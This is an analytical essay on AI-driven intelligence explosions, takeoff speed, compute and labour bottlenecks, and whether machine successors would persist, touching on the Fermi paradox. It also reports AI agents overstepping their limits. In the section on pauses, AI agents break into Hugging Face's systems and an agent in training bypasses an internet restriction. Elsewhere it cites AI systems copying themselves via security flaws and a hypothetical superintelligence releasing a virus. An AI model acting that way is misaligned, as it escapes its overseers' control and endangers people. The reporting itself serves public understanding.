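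Whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra research effort can make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on wages and computing costs at AI companies. In their baseline calculation, researchers and computing power substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop progress from accelerating. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, they found that the two hardly substitute for each other at all, so extra researchers achieve little without more chips. The data were too limited to show which version is right.

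Some improvements also help only when companies train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, capability is still 10,000. The better algorithms are useless until the company buys more chips. Past progress does seem to have favoured large scales, although this may be because companies expected to keep growing and looked for ideas that would suit bigger models. Researchers who had to work with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ideas and find them.

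People could be a bottleneck as well, if AI learns to do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out how much this matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't then exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

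where L is the capacity of the human researchers working alone. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far plenty of one task makes up for too little of another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible speed-up, σ close to 0 | Highest possible speed-up, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column applies Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking. Its values rise above 1 because people leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest. The need for people limits research severely when AI can do half the tasks, but only loosely when it can do 99%. A steady rise in the share of tasks that AI can do could therefore lift the cap slowly for years and then very quickly, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected from an AI that lacks one essential ability. The formula gives only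 the cap, though, and a shortage of chips could keep research far below it.

Progress may also come in spurts that end on their own. If AI is good at improving only some parts of training a model, Amdahl's law applies again and the other parts soon limit the gain. Some programs also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in speeding up existing code, and less in designing new kinds of model.

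An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. AI might become much better at the programming and mathematics that improve its own algorithms, but improve slowly at work that is harder to check or that needs data nobody has collected. The uneven scores of late 2026 already look somewhat like this. In such a takeoff, AI would far exceed human ability in some fields before matching it in others, so parity might no longer mark the start of the transition.

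Other feedback can loosen these limits, because better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes the loop in AI software from slower loops through chip design and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The critics doubt that AI can take over the remaining tasks that quickly.

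### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR tracks the best-known trend in AI's ability to do long tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, give a doubling time of about four months.

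These rates lead to very different horizons. Starting from 16 hours, two years of growth would bring the horizon to about five weeks if it doubles every 196 days, six months if it doubles every four months, and more than two years if it doubles every 89 days. METR can't yet tell which path AI is on. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with the present tasks. When a system completes almost every task in a test, the test can show only that its horizon is long. In June, METR said its figures for another new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

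Even a perfect measurement of this trend wouldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of investment. Companies have been adding staff and computing power all along, and more investment could make horizons double faster without any help from AI. The companies' own records show more directly what AI contributes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI at the company went from writing short snippets of code that engineers copied by hand to editing whole files. The company reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and tools, and that code per engineer had grown about eightfold since 2024. Anthropic also compared research decisions made by AI with those made by its own researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

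In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% isn't the α in the bottleneck formula, because leading a quarter of the projects doesn't mean being able to do a quarter of the tasks in every project, and the hardest quarter may matter more than the easiest.

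OpenAI's figures rose steeply too. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. Spending rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in over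 half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Most of these numbers measure what goes into research or how much code comes out. Researchers who spend $600 a day on agents presumably find them useful, but a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress.

A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a cleaner comparison, because its results are public. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. At that rate, the whole speed-up represents almost three years of work for one person, most of it spent on ideas that failed.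 METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves people to pick the rest with ladders. An agent's fast start on a new problem is therefore a poor guide to how far it will get. However, if each new generation of agents can make improvements that the last could not, there will always be some quick gains left.

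### Below the threshold, perhaps

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers into a test. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. With u as the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch index, the condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly the index responds to software efficiency. With r at 1, u must be above about 15%, which means a model one point better than its predecessor would have to raise the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

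To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 16 points lower than the model in the survey, and studies from its time hadn't shown any clear benefit, so they spread the fourfold gain over those 16 points, which gives about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold for the whole period would have required a roughly ninefold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they concluded that the feedback loops are getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration.

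Small changes to the inputs reverse that conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a lot. If the benefit per point rose steadily from zero, its latest value would be about 17%, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. If the engineers' true gain was only twofold, though, the latest value would be about 9% and the original conclusion would stand. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft, and they wouldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

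The index hasn't shown a recent acceleration. The best score rose much faster after April 2024 than before, but Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show a fairly steady rise of about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Over the same period, AI went from being a minor aid to writing most of Anthropic's code. Either that help has added little so far, or it has offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. The second explanation can't be ruled out, because benchmark scores don't identify what caused them to rise.

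Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for a machine better than leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming one arrives this century. Clark's forecast is compatible with a late date for human parity if automated AI research speeds up progress only slightly or only in a narrow area.

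### Progress in the laboratory and in the world

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this way of thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own speed. Companies have to reorganise work, train staff, satisfy regulators and learn which mistakes a system makes, and a new model's higher test scores don't speed up any of that.

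Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners at first just replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. The current evidence on AI is similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

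This argument is good for the economy but weaker for AI research, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own code the same day, without asking a hospital or a ministry to change anything. OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on agents fourfold in about two months. If the software loop is strong enough, machines inside a few companies could become far more capable than people while most offices still work as they did before. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that capability on tests isn't the same as power in the world, and that much of the knowledge AI needs comes from using it in real settings. The second reply resembles Kelly's point that thinking can't replace experiments.

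The two sides therefore disagree partly about what takeoff means. The ability of the best machines could make the transition in months while farming, medicine and government took decades. Forethought's scenario of a century of progress in a decade requires more than fast software, because progress in most technologies depends on factories, laboratories and people who agree to use the results. AI might speed up those steps too, by designing better factories or running robots, but estimates of r don't measure how long that would take.

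### Speed as a choice

An equation for r describes what happens if everyone continues as fast as possible, but in 2026 companies sometimes paused training. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) recounts that the company then paused product-related training by trial and reward for its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

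OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes the company's promise to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

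Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to ANI's report on the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary. Anthropic acted alone only on the first proposal. The other two require rivals' agreement, and a company that stops by itself mainly loses its lead.

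The pauses so far have been short. If AI's abilities double every four months, a two-week halt in training delays them by about a ninth of a doubling. The same halt would matter far more late in a runaway. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes eight days, less than the length of the halt. But by then people would have only about a month before the series of doublings ended, and OpenAI took about a week just to establish that its own agents had carried out the July attack.

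Other people can slow AI too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such opposition directly affects the speed of takeoff if progress depends heavily on computing power, but matters much less if software alone is enough, since the chips already in place could support a great deal of further research.

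### Where history still counts

Historical rates are the best evidence for the parts of a takeoff that still depend on people and physical things. We know how long it takes to build power stations and chip factories and to run drug trials. Anyone who forecasts that AI will double the economy within months has to explain how each of these steps would become many times faster. If they just assume that construction and clinical trials will move as fast as AI research, the historical record is a good reason to reject the forecast.

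History is also a check on equations in which feedback alone is enough to cause a runaway, because they would have predicted one decades ago. Programmers have used software to write better software since the 1950s, when they began to use programs that translate instructions into machine code. Computers have helped to design computers for nearly as long.

But the past is a poor guide to research that AI does entirely by itself. Societies have always been able to add researchers only as fast as people could raise and train them, and Hanson's and Roodman's figures describe growth under that limit. The r of 5 for computer chips shows that we can infer little from growth under the limit about growth without it. So history is a good guide while people still do an essential part of AI research, but it quickly becomes less reliable as that part approaches zero.

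For now, that favours starting from the recent trend of 14 points a year and requiring good evidence before departing far from it. The most useful evidence would be the index rising faster while staff and computing power kept growing at the same rate, since companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips. They can't do that indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 150,000. Growth in computing power will have to slow long before then, and AI progress will slow with it unless better software makes up the difference.

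## Would the intelligence that follows humans last?

The brief-phase claim would still hold if a chip shortage stretched takeoff over several centuries, but not if the machines then disappeared within a few thousand years. Persistence is also the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Researchers can test new AI systems every month, but nobody has ever observed a machine civilisation.

### Repair, copies and distance

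Dick gave several reasons for expecting machines to outlast organisms. A modular machine can replace worn parts and update old ones. It can also build better versions of itself and pass on everything it knows, while a human child has to start learning from nothing. Dick thought this gave a machine's knowledge "effective immortality". Machines can also tolerate vacuum, radiation, extreme temperatures and rapid acceleration better than organisms can. Rees and Livio suggested in Scientific American that machines might even prefer weightlessness, especially for building very large structures.

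Living in many places is probably the most valuable of these advantages. Suppose each outpost independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a disaster in any given century, and any surviving outpost can rebuild the others before the next century begins. The chance of losing all n outposts in the same century is then 0.01ⁿ.

| Outposts | Chance of losing all of them in a century | Median time until that happens |
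|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 6,900 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 693,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 69 million years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 6.9 billion years |

Four outposts would probably outlast the Sun, but only if disasters strike them independently. If some shared danger has a one-in-a-million chance each century of destroying every outpost, the median survival time can't exceed about 69 million years, however many outposts there are. A war between machines or a flaw in their shared software could reach every outpost, whereas an asteroid would strike only one. Shared flaws are more likely if the machines are copies of one another.

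Today's machines are nowhere near this independent. The two Voyager spacecraft, which left Earth in 1977, have worked for more than 45 years without physical repairs, but their power supplies are slowly running down. To outlast people, machines would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves. Even an AI far better than any human at mathematics could stop within months if nobody maintained the power grid.

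Dick's range for L, the lifetime of a technological civilisation, runs from 100 years to billions. He counted machines as part of the civilisation that built them, so L covers both the biological phase and whatever follows it. The lower end is how long humans, the only case anyone has observed, have had radio. Some people argue that civilisations are unstable and rarely last more than a few thousand years. Dick replied that individual civilisations have fallen, but human civilisation as a whole has continued for five millennia.

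For the upper end, he looked at natural disasters. Mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen every few tens of millions of years. He also cited an estimate that exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts should wipe out all life on a planet about every 200 million years, though Earth's history contradicts it. If no civilisation can survive such events, L is at most tens of millions of years. If some can, perhaps because part of the population lives in space, L could approach the age of the oldest possible civilisations, which Dick put at 1.7 to 8 billion years.

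The two ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 10 million, so it describes what is possible and isn't really an estimate. The upper end requires technology to overcome natural dangers without creating worse ones.

### Can machines escape natural selection?

Rees and Livio's idea that our successors would be peaceful depends on their claim that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection. If machines design their own successors, a design can improve without anything having to compete for food or die young.

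The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. None of these requires food, death or genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies already run many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones more widely. He adds that the speed of selection depends on how quickly generations pass. If AI systems could redesign themselves in minutes, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

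Selection could work quickly even in a population of contemplative machines. Suppose one machine in a billion belongs to a lineage that doubles every thousand years, while the others keep their numbers constant. After 30 doublings, or 30,000 years, that lineage would be as numerous as all the others combined. A billion years is more than 30,000 times as long. To stay in the majority, the contemplative machines would have to prevent every such lineage from growing for as long as they themselves lasted.

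Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that competition among minds that can copy themselves would favour those that work constantly and give up anything unprofitable, possibly including consciousness. He thought preventing this would require a "singleton", his word for a world order with one decision-making authority at the top. Hendrycks likewise accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop selection.

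Such coordination is difficult to maintain across many places. If two outposts are 10,000 light years apart, a question and its answer take 20,000 years, long enough for a lineage that doubles every thousand years to grow a million-fold. Spreading out protects machines from local disasters but makes it harder for any authority to keep them alike.

The successors could instead stop changing. If every machine checks each copy against the original and destroys any that differ, selection has almost no variation to act on. But Rees and Livio expected the successors to keep evolving for billions of years. That requires variation, and variation among machines that copy themselves allows selection.

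In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring. AI designers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival systems, so selection has less influence on the outcome. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders can select for docility, so competition to reproduce doesn't have to produce aggressive dogs.

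This is a good answer to Hendrycks as long as people decide which systems to copy. It doesn't help Rees and Livio much, because in their future people are no longer in charge. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent machines could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. If machines became each other's breeders instead, the breeders that spread most would tend to replace the rest.

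Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry agreed with them that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they exaggerated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. This disagreement is very important for present policy but has little bearing on the next billion years.

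Rees and Livio may still be right that machines will evolve faster than organisms. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in its summary of the work on evolvable AI that such systems could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

Selection wouldn't guarantee that machines keep improving, or even that they survive. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris modelled AI systems that design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each receives. Fitness in his model is the amount of computing power an AI's descendants get. He found that average fitness doesn't have to rise and can fall to zero, because an AI may design worse successors.

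Long-term success in Harris's model depends on the geometric mean of a lineage's growth over many generations, which punishes occasional disasters severely. For example, a lineage that triples in four generations and then loses 99% of its members in the fifth has changed by a factor of

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.81.

It shrinks by about a fifth every five generations, although it grows rapidly most of the time. Harris proved that fitness converges to the highest level the lineages can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay just like it. A lineage that can preserve a working design is therefore much safer than one that always replaces it.

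Even if machines survive, intelligence may not. A sea squirt larva uses a simple brain to swim, but most of that brain disappears once the animal settles on a rock. Selection might similarly favour machines that copy themselves using few resources and do little thinking. Life has lasted for almost four billion years, while a typical animal species lasts only a few million. Machines as a group might therefore last very long even if those that do a lot of thinking don't.

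### Garrett's two centuries

Garrett (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Rees and Livio. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, he proposed that AI ends almost all technological civilisations within 100 to 200 years. This would make AI a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilisation.

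Garrett based this on the different speeds at which two technologies develop. AI improves quickly because most of the work is computation. Settling other planets is slow because spacecraft need a lot of energy, materials have limits and space damages bodies. He thought superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth could take many decades or centuries, and he expected the same order in every civilisation. A civilisation confined to one planet can lose everything in a single disaster.

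He described two such disasters. Rival states might give AI control of weapons and then stumble into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus.

The virus would kill the machines' makers but not the machines themselves. Garrett doubted that a superintelligence would need biological beings, and he thought machine civilisations would be especially well suited to exploring space. This disaster would therefore end the organic phase early and begin a machine one, much as Rees and Livio predict. Garrett's proposal requires the machines to be destroyed too, and war is the only way he describes for this to happen. A settlement on Mars might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but it would offer less protection from a superintelligence that can cross space more easily than people can.

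The filter also has to catch almost everyone. Garrett used the Drake equation with fairly optimistic values for its other factors, which gives

N ≈ 0.01 × L,

where N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are detectable by radio. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 or 2, which fits the silence. But suppose that one civilisation in 1,000 escapes and remains detectable for a billion years. The average lifetime rises to about a million years, and N to about 10,000. To keep N at 10 or below, fewer than one civilisation in a million could escape.

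The silence doesn't show that L is short, because civilisations may rarely arise in the first place. Garrett's 0.01 includes a factor of 0.1 for the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise on a suitable planet, and he acknowledged that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the factor is one in a million, N is L divided by 10 million, so the galaxy would contain 0.1 civilisations on average even if they lasted a million years. In Garrett's 2025 model, an advancing civilisation may also stop being detectable without dying.

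*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) estimates similarly short lifetimes without involving AI. Its model depends on how many people are able to destroy civilisation and how likely each of them is to do so in a given year. If there are a million such people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year, the median lifetime is about 700 years, and only one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives for 56,000 years.

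This model again assumes a constant chance, so a civilisation that learned to detect and stop outbreaks might last much longer. Engineered diseases also don't infect machines, so they would prevent a machine civilisation only if they struck before people had built machines that could manage without them.

### One civilisation in a million

Dick got his figure of one biological civilisation in a million by dividing a biological phase of about a thousand years by a postbiological one of about a billion. If civilisations arise at a steady rate, the general formula for the biological share is

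B / (B + qS),

where B is the length of the biological phase, q is the fraction of civilisations that produce machine successors, and S is how long those successors last. Dick's estimate sets q at 1, because his Intelligence Principle implies that every civilisation that survives long enough will build them.

| Biological phase (B) | Fraction with successors (q) | Successors' lifetime (S) | Biological share |
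|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 | 1 billion years | 1 in a million |
| 300,000 years | 1 | 1 billion years | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000 years | 0.001 | 1 billion years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000001 | 1 billion years | half |
| 1,000 years | 0.1 | 10,000 years | half |

The second row counts from the origin of *Homo sapiens* rather than the start of technology. Dick's range for L allows the values in the last row as readily as it allows a billion years. His one-in-a-million figure therefore comes from the optimistic end of his range, although he presented it as a conclusion about the universe.

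In the third row, 999 civilisations out of 1,000 die without a successor. Yet 99.9% of the civilisations in existence at any moment are machines, because the few that succeed last so long. Rees and Livio could be right that any aliens we find will probably be electronic, even if nearly every species that reaches our stage dies out. The share of existing civilisations that are machines matters to astronomers deciding what to search for, but predicting humanity's future requires q. Finding many machine civilisations would reveal little about q unless we also knew how many civilisations had died without a successor.

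The formula counts each civilisation once, however large it is. If machines from one planet settle a million others, the biological share of inhabited places becomes much smaller still. But settling that many planets should also make the machines easier to notice.

### The silent sky

The Fermi paradox is harder to explain if machine civilisations last for billions of years. Self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years, so such civilisations would have had plenty of time to reach Earth before humans existed.

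Rees and Livio answered that the machines might have no wish to expand, and that human astronomers might not recognise their messages. This answer has to cover every civilisation. Suppose that the galaxy has produced 1,000 machine civilisations and that each has only a 1% chance of expanding visibly. The chance that none of them did is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If the galaxy has produced only ten, the chance is 90%, but then the main reason for the silence is that civilisations are rare.

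Popov suggested in a 2026 article that intelligent machines might all stay at home, because he thought people want to travel to the stars largely for prestige, which a rational machine wouldn't care about. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this about human motives but rejects the conclusion, because what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve knowledge, reduce the risk of extinction or study rare living worlds would have good reasons to send out probes. The probes could be small and hard to notice, so the machines might spread widely without anyone on Earth seeing them. Rees and Livio recommended looking for alien artefacts within the solar system.

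Any machine that uses a large share of a star's light must give off that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Searches for this heat so far are evidence against very large, energy-intensive civilisations nearby, but not against small ones or ones that use little energy.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence needs no special explanation. People usually put a single best guess into each part of the Drake equation, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. They gave an example with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain

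100 billion × 0.1⁹ = 100 civilisations.

That seems to make an empty galaxy almost impossible, but taking the full ranges into account gives a 21% chance of one, because the product is tiny if several factors happen to be small. Sandberg and his colleagues then used ranges based on current science, took the silence into account, and found a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If they are right, machine civilisations could typically last for billions of years and we would still see none, because none exist where we could see them.

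The hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, is an older reason to think that intelligence is rare. In this model, evolution had to pass several steps so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the model in 2025. They suggested that such steps may not exist, and that complex life had to wait for changes in the environment, such as enough oxygen in the air. Some steps that seem to have happened only once may also have happened several times, with the other lineages since lost. If so, intelligence may be common on planets like Earth, which would make the silence harder to explain. But Mills and colleagues did not measure how often life begins, which is the most uncertain factor in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation.

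Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes, gave a third explanation with three colleagues in 2021. They assumed that some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from appearing there. Everyone who wonders about the silence must then live in a region the expanders haven't reached. We might not see them approaching either, because their light arrives only shortly before they do. If a civilisation starts expanding d light years away at a fraction v of light speed, the warning time in years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, is

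d × (1/v − 1).

A civilisation travelling to us from a billion light years away would arrive a billion years after the light from its departure if it moved at half the speed of light, 111 million years after at 90% and 10 million years after at 99%.

Hanson and his colleagues estimated that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Their model assumes that intelligence requires several hard steps, so the chance that it has appeared rises steeply with time. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Most civilisations should therefore arise long after today, around stars that burn for much longer than the Sun. The team explains our early appearance by proposing that expanding civilisations will have taken the available space by then. If Mills and colleagues are right,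 our early appearance may not need that explanation.

Their model also conflicts with Rees and Livio's picture, because its successors persist but are far from contemplative. If expanding civilisations develop from quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them could ever start to expand.

The lack of any detected signs of alien civilisations counts most strongly against a universe in which machine civilisations are common, long-lived and conspicuous, and have had time to reach us. If any one of those conditions were false, that could explain the silence, so we can't infer from the silence alone how long machine civilisations last.

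### Why are we among the few?

If conscious machines outnumber biological minds by a million to one, it seems odd that we are biological, because a mind picked at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being so. Gott raised this puzzle for our own lineage when he asked why he wasn't an intelligent machine, and Dick's estimate extends it to the whole universe.

The puzzle can work as an argument against long-lived machines. In one possible universe, one mind in a million is biological, and in another, half are. If we reason as though we had been picked at random, we are 500,000 times as likely to be biological in the second universe. Being biological would therefore reduce someone's confidence of living in the first universe from 99.9% to about 0.2%. The argument is suspicious because it would let such a simple observation outweigh almost any evidence from engineering or astronomy.

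One reply, which also works against Gott's argument, is that machines may have no experiences, so nobody could have found themselves to be one. Rees and Livio said a future of unconscious machines would seem rather bleak. If machines are unconscious, human-level intelligence could still be a brief phase, but consciousness would be brief as well.

Another reply is that we shouldn't treat ourselves as chosen at random from all intelligent beings. Machine minds that had existed for a billion years would know that they were machines and that their kind had survived, while we don't know whether ours will. If we should compare ourselves only with beings who share our ignorance, the old machines are excluded and our position isn't surprising. However, different comparison groups give very different answers, and no rule for choosing one is generally accepted.

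A third reply, also familiar from the debate over Gott's argument, is that a universe with more observers is more likely to contain us. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. Suppose that both universes have 1,000 biological minds. The first also has about a billion machine minds, and the second has 1,000. Multiplying the number of minds by the biological share gives

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 and 2,000 × 1/2 = 1,000.

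The two effects cancel exactly, so being biological is no evidence for either universe. But the same assumption has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". If physicists are choosing between two theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, the philosopher can tell them without an experiment that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

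We could also be wrong about being biological. If machine civilisations run detailed simulations of their ancestors, some minds that believe they live on Earth in the 21st century may be programs. If we are among them, we are in the majority and the puzzle disappears, but this requires long-lived machines that can and want to create such minds.

Anyone who rejects all these replies has to conclude that machine minds are much rarer than Dick's estimate suggests. Civilisations might seldom produce them, or might not survive long, as Garrett proposed. Each civilisation might also end up with a few enormous minds instead of billions of small ones. Machines could then dominate the galaxy for billions of years even though most minds that ever lived were biological.
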